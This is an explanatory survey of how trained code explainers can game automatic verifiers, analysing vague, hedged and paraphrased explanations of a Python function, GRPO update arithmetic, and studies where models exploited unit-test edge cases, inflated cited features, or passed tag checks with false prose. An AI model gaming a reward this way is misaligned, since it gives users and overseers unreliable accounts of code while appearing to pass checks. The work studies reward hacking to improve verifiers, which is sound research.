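# How code explanations game their verifiers through vagueness, hedging and paraphrase

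## How explanations of code are checked and rewarded

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a program does. Language models write these explanations in coding assistants, documentation tools and programming courses, and developers can train a model, the *explainer*, to write better ones by rewarding it for good ones. Paying a person to read every explanation during training would cost too much, so an automatic *verifier* (a program, a model or a procedure) checks each explanation against the code and scores it. If the verifier checks only for false statements, training may favour explanations that are true but useless, because the explainer can pass by writing something too vague to be false, by weakening its claims with words such as "may", or by restating the code line by line.

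Much of the closest evidence on this problem comes from related research on formal specifications, the automatic grading of students' explanations, and training for factual accuracy, so it matters what kind of text each study examined.

### Who relies on an explanation

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications*, consider users who cannot read code. These users can request software from a coding assistant in plain language, but they can judge the result only by the accompanying explanation. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for explanations that a non-expert can follow and that software can check against the program.

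People who can read code do not always read it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 computer science students short Java programs to study, half of them with access to a chatbot. The students said they checked the chatbot's output against their own reading when the code was complex and accepted it directly when the code was simple. Some read the explanation instead of the code. Quiz scores were near the maximum with and without the chatbot, so the study cannot show whether this habit did any harm.

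*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of harm, from an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw functions paired with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. Most items also had a comment explaining the assertion, though not the whole program. Participants were right about correct assertions 74% of the time and about incorrect ones 49% of the time. The comments did not improve their judgements overall. Poor comments lowered the odds of a right judgement compared with good ones (odds ratio 0.58), and they raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment.

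Models from two or three years ago often gave false explanations. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) inspected 540 comments that three models had written for Java methods. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those from the open model StarCoder. Current models probably do better. Explanations can also be shallow, according to the programmers in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) who asked GitHub Copilot for them while working on an existing codebase. Well-designed explanations can help a lot. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) cites an experiment in which programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with a tool that attached short explanations to the code, against 65.0% with an ordinary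 chatbot in the editor.

### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning turns the verifier's scores into changes in the explainer. For each program the explainer writes several explanations, the verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-scored explanations become more likely. One widely used family of algorithms, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each explanation only with the others written for the same program, as Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, describe. If explanation $i$ has reward $r_i$, its weight in the update is

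$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the verifier passes three of four explanations, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing explanation gets a weight of about +0.58 and the failing one about −1.73. Training makes the failing text much less likely and the other three somewhat more likely, however much those three differ in quality, because the update uses only the score. If all four pass, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that program.

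This can lead to a *reward hack*, which is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure. For example, *CodeForge-MA* (2026) trained models to write code, using the share of unit tests a program passed as the reward and a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, the model repeatedly produced very short programs that exploited odd edge cases in the automatically generated tests and did not do the task.

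The reward for describing code is traditionally computed without running any code. All three systems for this task that Masud and colleagues discuss reward overlap with a human-written reference text, measured by BLEU or ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. Overlap is a poor guide to accuracy because one wrong word can make a comment false while barely changing the score. Kang and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between a comment's BLEU score and its accuracy.

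An early attempt to bring execution into the training of explanations is LeDex, which Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *LEDEX*, presented in 2024. Its explanations concern faulty code: what is wrong with a program and how to repair it. The team collected wrong solutions to programming problems and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for an explanation and a repaired program. They then ran the repair against the problem's tests. If the repair passed, they counted the explanation as correct too, which gave them 13,735 accepted pairs. They fine-tuned smaller models on these pairs and went on to reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the repair and the explanation. To reward an explanation $e$, they converted it and the accepted explanations of the same faulty program into numerical vectors, took the average similarity $S(e)$, and rescaled it:

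$$R(e) = \frac{50 \cdot S(e) - 35}{3}$$

A similarity of 0.7 thus earns nothing, 1.0 earns +5 and 0.4 earns −5. On 50 problems, developers rated the StarCoder model's explanations at 1.73 out of 5 before training, 2.60 after fine-tuning and 2.76 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning. No step of LeDex checks an explanation's claims. Jiang and colleagues point out that a correct explanation can precede a failed repair. A model may also write an empty or mistaken explanation and still repair the program, which adds a bad explanation to the set that later ones have to resemble.

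### Correct and informative: an example

Checking an explanation directly requires defining what makes it correct. The example throughout is the following Python function, which takes a list `xs` and a non-negative integer `k`.

```python
def f(xs, k):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out[-k:]
```

The loop collects the distinct elements of `xs` in `out`, in order of first appearance. For `k` of 1 or more, the slice `out[-k:]` is the last `k` elements of `out`, or all of `out` if it has fewer than `k`. When `k` is 0, the slice is the whole list, because `out[-0:]` is the same as `out[0:]`. With `xs` = [3, 1, 3, 2], the loop produces [3, 1, 2]. Then `f(xs, 2)` returns [1, 2], and `f(xs, 0)` returns [3, 1, 2], though most readers would expect an empty list.

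Here are five explanations of `f`, with the outputs that each one allows for this `xs`.

| | Explanation | Allowed at k = 2 (actual: [1, 2]) | Allowed at k = 0 (actual: [3, 1, 2]) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Collects the distinct elements of xs in order of first appearance and returns the last k of them, or all of them if k is 0 or larger than their number." | [1, 2] | [3, 1, 2] |
| B | "Returns the last k distinct elements." | [1, 2] | [ ] |
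| C | "Processes a list and returns the relevant part." | any part of the list | any part of the list |
| D | "Creates an empty list out. Goes through each x in xs. If x is not in out, appends it to out. Returns the slice of out from −k to the end." | [1, 2] | [3, 1, 2] |
| E | "May remove duplicates and typically returns up to k items." | anything | anything |

B is false only at `k` = 0, if we read it charitably as using the same ordering as A and returning all the elements when there are fewer than `k`. C is a *vague description*, which many different programs would satisfy. D is a *line-by-line paraphrase*, which puts each statement into words but leaves out the purpose of the whole. E uses *hedges*, words that weaken a claim. "May" covers both removing duplicates and keeping them, and "typically" allows an exception on any input.

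Let $P$ be the set of input-output pairs that the program produces, and let $S(e)$ be the set of pairs that an explanation $e$ allows. The explanation is *correct* (logicians say sound) if $P \subseteq S(e)$, meaning that it allows everything the program does. It is more *informative* (more complete) the smaller $S(e)$ is, because it rules out every pair outside $S(e)$. A, C, D and E are correct. B is not, because it excludes a pair that `f` produces, in which `xs` is [3, 1, 3, 2], `k` is 0 and the output is [3, 1, 2]. Yet B rules out nearly everything that `f` does not do, whereas C rules out little and E, read literally, rules out nothing.

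Kaufman and colleagues used the same idea to sort the comments in their experiment, but compared them with the assertion instead of the program. An exact comment allows the same pairs as the assertion, an over-specified one allows fewer, and an under-specified one allows more. An incorrect comment wrongly allows some pairs and wrongly excludes others. Compared with `f` in this way, C and E are under-specified, and B is incorrect because it also allows an empty list, which `f` never returns for this `xs`.

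The definitions cover only behaviour. A and D allow the same pairs, although a reader can see immediately from A that `k` = 0 returns everything, but has to work it out from D by knowing how Python treats a slice from −0. The definitions also assume that we already know which pairs a sentence allows. The programming language determines this for an assertion, but a person or program has to interpret a sentence like C, and verifiers differ mainly in how they interpret such sentences.

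### Counterexample checks

A *counterexample check* turns an explanation's claims about a runnable program into tests or assertions, then searches for an input on which a claim fails. The explanation passes unless the check finds one. For example, the check might derive from B the claim that `f` returns an empty list when `k` is 0, run `f([3, 1, 3, 2], 0)`, and find that the claim is false. If it never tries `k` = 0, B passes. C and E make no claims definite enough to test, so they can outscore B, as the next section explains.

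Kang and colleagues built a working version for Java comments, which they call document testing. A language model receives the comment and the method's signature (its name and arguments) but not the method's body, since sight of the code might lead it to test the code's behaviour and not the comment's claims. The model first rewrites the comment as properties of the form "WHEN a condition holds, THEN the method does this". It then writes three tests for each property, with the class's constructors and some existing tests as a guide. The system runs the tests against the real method, ignores any that do not compile, and scores the comment as

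$$\text{score} = n_{\text{pass}} - w \cdot n_{\text{fail}}$$

where $n_{\text{pass}}$ and $n_{\text{fail}}$ count the tests that pass and fail, and $w$ sets how heavily a failure counts. The score worked best with $w$ above 10, so that failures decided the matter and passes mostly broke ties. That fits the way Kang and colleagues labelled the comments, since a single false statement made a comment inaccurate.

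A language model writes the tests, and some are wrong. On comments by GPT-3.5, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random accurate comment scores above a random inaccurate one) was 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. One possible cut-off would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. That is useful for flagging comments to a developer, but it would be a noisy training reward. Having a newer model write the tests might well reduce the noise.

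Assertions avoid the problem of interpretation. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, train models to insert *executable checkpoints*, assertions placed inside a program that state what should be true at that point. In `f`, a checkpoint before the last line could be `assert len(out) == len(set(out))`, which holds only if `out` contains no duplicates. To test such checkpoints they use *mutants*, deliberately altered versions of the program, each with one plausible bug. They score an assertion twice:

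$$\text{correctness} = \frac{\text{tests on which it holds every time the run reaches it}}{\text{tests whose run reaches it}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{eligible mutants on which it fails}}{\text{eligible mutants}}$$

A mutant is eligible if its altered line comes before the checkpoint and its run reaches the checkpoint. A mutant of `f` that appends every element, including duplicates, would count against an assertion that failed to detect it. A mutant that returns the first `k` elements would not count, because its altered line comes after the checkpoint.

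Le-Anh and colleagues kept a teacher model's annotated program as training data only if every assertion held on all the correct runs that reached it and rejected at least 90% of its eligible mutants. They found that models without this training tend to write assertions that are true but weak. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, scored 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. After training, it scored 0.81 and 0.68. The two scores were used to filter data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates selected examples, and never as a reward. The study tested formal assertions, not prose, but its scores are measurable stand-ins for the two definitions above.

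### Rebuild checks

In a *rebuild check*, a second model writes a program from the explanation without seeing the original code, and the verifier compares the two programs' behaviour. *FaithfulPersona* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for explanations of solutions to 169 competition problems. It scores each explanation by Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rebuilt programs passes all the hidden tests.

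Hidden tests are seldom available for ordinary code. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, get around this with fuzzing, the automatic generation of large numbers of inputs. The second model receives the summary together with the function's signature and the import statements it needs. Both programs then run on the generated inputs $T$, and the summary's correctness score is the share on which the original $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ agree:

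$$C = \frac{|\{t \in T : x(t) = \hat{x}(t)\}|}{|T|}$$

This score falls when an explanation leaves too much out, unlike the verdict of a counterexample check. C contains almost nothing the second model can build from. D, however, contains nearly the whole program. A later section discusses this weakness, which Dristi and Dwyer address with a separate score for abstraction.

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) applies a similar test to a model's reasoning, using what it calls *executable explanations*. Each explanation is a series of operations on named variables and may not contain intermediate values or the final answer. A separate verifier, a language model combined with arithmetic and matching tools, receives the steps without the question and must reach the right answer. On 200 questions from CRUXEval, a benchmark about how short Python functions behave, GPT-4o-mini answered 44.9% correctly, averaged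 over four prompting methods. The verifier recovered 94.9% of those correct answers from the steps alone, so steps that trace code are evidently easy to follow without seeing the question. However, these steps explain only how to reach one answer, which is narrower than describing a function. Yang also used the check to evaluate models, not to train them.

### Language-model judges

The simplest verifier to set up is a language model that receives the code, the explanation, and criteria such as accuracy or completeness, and returns a grade. It needs no tests and works on code that can't run on its own. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) cites moderate to high agreement between GPT-4 and human raters of code summaries, especially on whether the content is adequate. But *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared five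 models with nine people on about 1,200 summaries, and even the best model, GPT-4-turbo, often misjudged the summaries' quality. Kang and colleagues had earlier asked GPT-3.5 directly whether comments and code were inconsistent, and its answers had no statistically significant relation to the comments' accuracy.

All of these judges are old models, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's. Dristi and Dwyer's objection, that a judge grades by reasoning about the text without running the program, applies to models of any age. At `k` = 0, a judge would have to account for what Python does with `-0`, whereas a test only has to run the code. But a judge can also grade qualities that running the program can't reveal, such as whether an explanation is too trivial to be worth reading. In a comparison cited by *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with experts 94.6%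 of the time on whether a summary was trivial and 72% of the time on whether it was sufficient. Such a judge would probably recognise C as empty, but would be less reliable on whether B had left something out.

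## Why a check that only looks for errors rewards saying less

Suppose a counterexample check runs `f` on `xs` = [3, 1, 3, 2] with every `k` from 0 to 4. Only B fails, because of its mistake at `k` = 0. A and D predict all five outputs correctly, and C and E are too indefinite for any of these outputs to contradict.

Yet a reader who has only B can predict four of the five outputs, while a reader who has only C or E can't predict any. B should fail, because it would mislead anyone who calls `f` with `k` = 0. But C and E get the same mark as A, so an explainer that has written B can pass either by finding out what happens at 0 and writing A, or by writing something that says less.

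### Weakening never makes a correct explanation incorrect

An explanation $e'$ is weaker than $e$ if it allows every input-output pair that $e$ allows, and perhaps others, so that $S(e) \subseteq S(e')$. If $e$ is correct, then

$$P \subseteq S(e) \subseteq S(e')$$

and $e'$ is correct too. Deleting a claim weakens an explanation, and so does adding "may" or replacing a precise term with a general one. None of these changes can turn a correct explanation into an incorrect one.

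The same holds for a check that tries only some inputs. A counterexample to $e$ is a pair that the program produces and $e$ excludes. Since $e'$ excludes nothing that $e$ allows, every counterexample to $e'$ is also a counterexample to $e$. So if the check finds no error in $e$, it will find none in $e'$ on the same inputs. Trying more inputs would expose more false claims, but it would never show that a true claim had been weakened.

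Weakening a false explanation can also make it correct. "Returns a list of elements of `xs` without duplicates" allows everything B allows and also [3, 1, 2] at `k` = 0, so it is correct. The explainer has to know how Python treats a slice from −0 to correct B to A, but can weaken B to this sentence without knowing anything about `k`.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a closely related point about scientific theories. Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled friends who admired Marx, Freud and Adler because their theories seemed able to explain practically everything in their fields. Whatever happened counted as confirmation. E has the same kind of success, since it fits any output that `f` could produce. Popper also put the point in terms of probability, in a passage that the blogger icarus5000, in *이론은 많은 주장할수록 확률이 적어진다*, reproduces: "the more a statement asserts,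 the less probable it is". This follows from the multiplication rule. For any two claims $a$ and $b$,

$$\Pr(a \text{ and } b) = \Pr(a) \cdot \Pr(b \text{ given } a) \le \Pr(a)$$

Popper concluded that science can't be aiming at high probability, because scientists want theories with a lot of content. If a verifier rewards only the absence of errors, high probability becomes the explainer's only aim.

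The two sides of the inequality are equal when $b$ is certain given $a$, so an explainer that never made mistakes would lose nothing by being specific. Better models should therefore have less incentive to be vague, but a check that only looks for errors gives even a perfect model no incentive to be informative.

### Three ways to score a list of claims

How much an explainer gains by saying less depends on how the verifier combines its findings into a reward. Suppose each claim in an explanation independently has a 95% chance of being true, and the verifier detects every false one. The table shows the average reward under three common rules.

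| Scoring rule | Ten claims | One claim | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing: 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Penalty: −1 for each false claim | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fraction of the claims that are true | 0.95 | 0.95 | undefined |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, an explanation with $n$ claims passes with probability $0.95^n$, which is about 0.60 for ten. The explainer does best by making no claims, because adding a claim can never raise the chance of passing. A less thorough verifier reduces the advantage of brevity without removing it. If it caught only half of the false claims, ten claims would pass about 78% of the time and one claim 97.5%. Correlated errors also reduce the advantage. If the ten claims were false only when a single misreading of the code made them all false, they would pass 95% of the time, the same as one claim.

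Mistakes by the verifier have a similar effect. Document testing runs three tests for each property of a Java comment, so a comment with ten properties would get 30 tests. If each test had a 1% chance of failing because the test itself was wrong, an accurate comment with ten properties would fail at least one test about 26% of the time, compared with about 3% for an accurate comment with one property. If a single failure were enough to reject an explanation, even an explainer that made no mistakes would do better by saying less.

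The penalty rule also favours silence, because each further claim lowers the score by 0.05 on average and can't raise it. A heavier penalty would only lower the score more. If true claims earned credit, a claim would be worth making when the explainer was confident enough in it. The section on hedging gives the confidence required.

Scoring an explanation by the fraction of its claims that are true doesn't penalize it for length alone, but still rewards the explainer for choosing safe claims. Suppose nine of its ten claims are obvious and 99% likely to be true, while the tenth says what `f` does at `k` = 0 and is 60% likely to be true. The expected score is 0.951. Dropping the tenth claim raises it to 0.99, even though that is the claim a reader most needs. The explainer can also hide mistakes among trivial truths. An explanation with one true claim and one false one scores 0.5, but adding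 eight truths such as "`xs` is a list" raises its score to 0.9. The fraction is undefined when there are no claims, so the designer has to choose a score for that case. If the designer chooses 1, no explanation can beat saying nothing. Choosing 0 still lets the explainer get a nearly perfect expected score with a single safe claim.

An error rate of about 5% per claim is realistic for at least one kind of technical writing. In *SaltBench*, Hickey (2026) had coding agents write specifications and proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Two groups of agents got the same instructions, except that agents in one group also had to explain their main formal statement in words, say why it held, and add a one-line comment to each helper definition. Reader models then looked for sentences that were false about the agent's own Lean code. A sentence counted as false if a reader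 flagged it and a separate session, given the whole file, confirmed the error.

Agents that had to write explanations produced 915 scored sentences, of which 39 (4.3%) were false. The control group wrote only 39 sentences, and none was false. Asking for explanations clearly increased the amount of prose, and with it the number of errors, but these results don't establish that it made the prose less truthful. If both groups had the same error rate, 39 control sentences would contain no errors about 19% of the time (the one-sided p-value). The control group's sentences were also all one-line comments, and neither group wrote a false one-line comment, so the totals compare different kinds of text. If errors at the 4.3% rate were independent, ten sentences would all be true about 65% of the time. A check that rejects any explanation containing an error would therefore fail about a third of ten-sentence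 explanations and pass every agent that wrote nothing.

Hickey tested whether another model could understand the two groups' Lean files, but the scores were 97% or higher in both groups, which left little room to show any benefit from the additional prose.

### What one training step does

Suppose eight explanations of the same program are each scored all or nothing. Four are vague and all pass, while only two of the four specific ones do.

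| Explanations | Number | Reward | Difference from the mean of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, pass | 4 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Specific, pass | 2 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Specific, fail | 2 | 0 | −0.75 |

The vague explanations score 0.25 above the mean, while the specific ones average 0.5, which is 0.25 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of these differences but not their sign. The update therefore makes vague writing more likely and specific writing, on the whole, less likely. It gives the two accurate, specific explanations no more weight than the vague ones.

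More generally, let $v$ be the share of vague explanations in the group and $s$ the pass rate of the specific ones. The mean reward is $v + (1 - v)s$, so

$$\text{vague: } +(1-v)(1-s) \qquad \text{specific, on average: } -v(1-s)$$

Vague explanations earn more reward on average whenever a group contains both kinds and the specific ones sometimes fail. In a later group with six vague explanations and two specific ones, of which one passes, the vague ones score 0.125 above the mean and the specific ones average 0.375 below it. Once all eight are vague, they all pass, so the updates stop and the reward can't bring specific explanations back.

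However, the update also makes accurate specific explanations more likely than inaccurate ones, so $s$ can rise during training, and if it reached 1, vagueness would have no advantage. Whether this happens before the explainer becomes vague probably depends on how difficult the programs are. The explainer can adopt vague wording for every program at once, but it has to understand each program to make accurate specific claims about it.

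The halt at the end also happens in practice. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a small rule-based program had allowed or blocked a software agent's action. The program considers ten features of each request, such as the user's role and level of authentication. The team could compute exactly which features determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation as well as the reward it received. They measured true quality by combining how many of the cited features mattered with how many of the features in a minimal reason for the decision were cited.

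In one run the verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so all eight in a group usually received the same reward, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no update. True quality was 0.731 before training and 0.714 after it, a difference within the margin of error. Two runs that used the exact measure as the reward reached an average of 0.871. In a replication on different hardware, however, one of the runs with this verifier ended 0.094 below its control while the verifier's scores stayed nearly perfect.

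A controlled comparison on a different task shows that the choice of verifier can cause models to drop the content a task was meant to elicit. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a logical rule that distinguishes eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A verifier that checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly will also accept a list such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound", which is true but doesn't help classify any other train. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with this label check and the other with a verifier that checked the answer again after renaming the trains, so that a real rule still worked but a list of names did not. In the model trained with the label check, a gap between its scores on the two checks appeared midway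 through training and kept growing, while in the other model the gap stayed close to zero.

The reward had the same defect as a counterexample check. It tested whether the output was true of the cases at hand, but not whether it contained the general statement the task required. However, these answers are lists of names, which are definite rather than vague, and the study covers only one family of logic puzzles.

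### Claims that the verifier cannot test

Each claim so far has been true or false on some input, but many sentences in real explanations don't lead to a test. Some, like C, are empty. Others are valuable, such as a statement that a function's purpose is to list a site's most recent visitors. A verifier that can't tell the two kinds apart has to apply the same rule to both, whether that is to pass them, fail them or skip them.

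Suppose an explanation makes ten claims and is scored by the fraction that are true. The verifier can test only six of them, five true and one false. The table shows the original score and what happens to it if the explainer rewords one of the six so that the verifier can no longer test it.

| Rule for untestable claims | Original score | After blurring the false claim | After blurring a true claim |
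|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Fail | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Skip | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

If the verifier passes untestable claims, making a claim too vague to test can raise the explainer's score but never lower it. Doing this to one of the six claims at random, without identifying the wrong one, would raise the expected score from 0.90 to about 0.92.

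If the verifier skips blurred claims, choosing which claims to blur at random leaves the expected score at 0.83, so blurring raises it only when the explainer can tell which of its claims are doubtful. Language models often have some idea of this, so skipping still leaves a loophole, though a smaller one. Under an all-or-nothing scoring rule, however, a skipped claim can't cause a failure, so skipping is equivalent to passing, and C would pass without the verifier having tested anything.

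Counting untestable claims as failures removes the gain from blurring, but it also marks a true statement of purpose as an error. The explainer in the table could raise its score from 0.50 to 0.83 by deleting its four untestable claims, even if they were the most useful sentences in the explanation. The remaining claims would tend to be about individual inputs, outputs and lines of code, so this rule could push the explainer from vagueness towards line-by-line paraphrase.

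Document testing, which gives credit for passed tests and a heavier penalty for failed ones, falls between these rules. A comment that yields no usable tests, like C, scores 0. If each pass adds 1 point and each failure subtracts 20, A would score 9 for passing nine tests, and B would score −12 for passing eight and failing one. C would beat B but lose to A. An explainer confident that it could write A would have a reason to try, which it wouldn't have under an all-or-nothing check.

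In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations above their true quality on average. Despite its title, the paper does not measure what happens when a verifier passes untestable claims. One of its verifiers checked only whether the features an explanation cited were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing every feature is always sufficient, and the model learned to cite more of them, with the average rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A verifier that measured only how much of a minimal reason the explanation covered had a similar effect, with a final score of 0.974 and true quality of 0.692.

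These models learned to say more, whereas a counterexample check rewards saying less. The two results are consistent, because these verifiers did not penalize irrelevant content, while a counterexample check does not penalize missing content. The direction of the effect was fairly robust. Training on the sufficiency check reduced true quality compared with a control in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the effect was not robust. The reductions ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and the team could not explain the difference.

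Arunkumar and colleagues advise making a verifier too strict rather than too lenient if a designer has to choose, because lenient verifiers did more damage in their experiments for the same amount of misranking. This advice doesn't settle whether a verifier of code explanations should fail untestable claims. The strict verifiers that did damage in those experiments did it through random noise, which weakens the training signal without steering it in any direction. A rule that fails every statement of purpose is a systematic error, and an explainer can learn to respond by leaving purpose out.

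A verifier can also ignore the prose and check only a structured summary attached to it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to explain a short program and then tag properties such as its running time, its memory use and whether it is correct. An additional training objective required the model's internal representation of the explanation to contain enough information to predict the tags. The models met that objective completely and wrote the tags with about 98% accuracy, but their fluent prose described other programs. Given selection sort, a model correctly tagged the running time as quadratic, while its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a linear running time. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the prose stated the right running time about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among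 three options.

The prose was false partly by design. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained the models on programs paired with explanations of different programs, to see whether the additional objective would make the prose more accurate. It did not, even when they made its weight 10,000 times larger. They argue that no weight could have worked, because the objective acts on the model's internal representation and not on the words it chooses. The models were also tiny by current standards, the largest being GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, so the false prose is not a reward hack, and its frequency can't be used to estimate how often a capable explainer would write correct tags beside false prose. The experiment does show that a model can perfectly satisfy a check on its structured claims while the text beside them remains wrong.

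Ananthula and Kumarappan propose reinforcement learning as the remedy, with a verifier that scores the claims the model writes. For code explanations, that would help only with the sentences the verifier scores. If it scored the tags and skipped the prose, training would not reward the explainer for making the prose true, let alone informative.

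## Vague and generic descriptions that pass verification

C and E contain almost no information about `f`, so a reader would probably notice the problem. Most vague descriptions are harder to spot because they describe part of the program correctly but omit something important. How a verifier treats them depends on what is missing.

### What a vague description leaves out

The description "Processes `xs` and returns a new list" doesn't say what the function `f` does to the items in `xs`. A test generator, such as the language model in document testing, could still check that `f` returns a list and leaves `xs` unchanged. Both tests would pass, but they would also pass for a function that returned a sorted copy of the list or a new list with every number doubled.

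"Filters the list" names an operation but leaves out the condition. It allows slightly better tests, since every element a filter returns must come from the original list. `f` passes these tests too, but so would a function that kept only the even numbers.

The description "Returns the last `k` distinct elements and handles edge cases appropriately" doesn't specify what happens in edge cases, such as when `k` is 0, so the result depends on the test generator's guess. If the generated test expects an empty list, the test fails and the description gets the same mark as B. If the generator writes no test for that case, the description passes.

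The description "Takes the inputs, performs the necessary steps and returns the result" leaves out everything specific to `f`. A generator can do little with it except check that the function runs without an error.

A language-model judge's verdict would depend largely on its instructions. A judge that checks only for false statements would probably accept all of these sentences. A judge that also checks for omissions should detect a missing operation or condition, since both are visible in the code. As with C and B earlier, it would probably reject the completely generic sentence more reliably than the one that skips the edge case.

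### Measuring what a correct description leaves out

A *postcondition* is a formal statement of what a program guarantees about its output. A computer can test it, like an assertion, for correctness and for how much it rules out.

The table below translates the vague sentences, and then A, into postconditions for `f`. Here `result` is the function's return value and `distinct(xs)` is the list of distinct elements in order of first appearance. The last column shows how many of five mutants each postcondition catches when the tests use `xs` = [3, 1, 3, 2] and every `k` from 0 to 4. One mutant keeps duplicates, one returns the first `k` elements instead of the last `k`, one returns an empty list at `k` = 0, one adds 1 to each element before storing it, and one returns the number of elements instead of the elements.

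| What the description leaves out | Postcondition | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Everything particular to `f` | `True` | 0 of 5 |
| The operation | `isinstance(result, list)` | 1 of 5 |
| The condition | `isinstance(result, list) and all(x in xs for x in result)` | 2 of 5 |
| The edge case | `k == 0 or result == distinct(xs)[-k:]` | 4 of 5 |
| Nothing (A) | `result == distinct(xs)[-k:]` | 5 of 5 |

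All five postconditions hold for `f` on every test, so a verifier that looked only for errors would give them the same mark.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, introduced a measure of completeness for postconditions that language models write from a description of a function, a task they call nl2postcond. They count a postcondition as correct if a reference program satisfies it on every test, and they measure a correct postcondition's completeness by the share of mutants it catches. Le-Anh and colleagues later used much the same measure for assertions inside a program.

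To get realistic mutants, the researchers had a language model attempt the same programming task repeatedly and kept distinct attempts that failed at least one test. They thought the traditional method, changing a single operator in a correct program, produced errors too unlike the mistakes people make.

One of their examples shows how a weaker postcondition can succeed where a fuller one fails. The task is to replace each space in a string with an underscore, and each run of more than two spaces with a dash. GPT-4 wrote a complicated, incorrect postcondition when they asked it to cover the whole behaviour. When they asked for a simple one covering a single aspect, it correctly wrote that the result contains no spaces. Only the simple postcondition would earn a reward under a check for errors, although it doesn't check for underscores or dashes.

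GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems, depending on the prompt, and the correct ones caught up to 81% of the buggy programs on average. But the problems were short, self-contained Python functions with fairly detailed descriptions.

### PostcondBench

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) applies the idea to real software. It has 420 methods, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 popular GitHub projects. Each method has a comment of more than 15 words, meets a minimum length or complexity, and has tests that run at least 90% of its lines. The methods have about 24 mutants each, on average. Some mutants were made using fixed rules, such as replacing a return value with `None`, and a language model wrote the others by changing a single line. Every mutant fails at least one of the project's own tests.

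A set of postconditions is correct if it holds throughout the project's tests of the original method, and complete if it also catches every mutant. Completeness is a stricter standard than the score Endres and colleagues used, because a single surviving mutant makes a set incomplete. The standard is achievable, since GPT-5-mini or a pair of human experts had already written a complete set for every method.

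Zhang and Zhai tested five models from 2025. Each model received the code, the comment or both, and made five attempts in each setting. The table gives the chance of success on a single attempt, averaged over the three settings and both languages.

| Model | Correct | Complete | Share of correct outputs that were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 32.9% |
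| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40.1% |

For every model except GPT-5, fewer than half of the correct outputs were complete. The top model also depends on the measure. A verifier that checked only for errors would rank Claude first, although two thirds of Claude's correct outputs missed at least one mutant.

GPT-5 did best on completeness, but reached at most 17% in Python and 43% in Java. The Python figure is low partly because its Python postconditions were seldom correct. The code-only setting is the closest to explanation, since an explainer normally sees the code. In that setting, GPT-5's postconditions were correct 49.3% of the time and complete 29.0% of the time. When it saw only the comment, they were complete 17.7% of the time.

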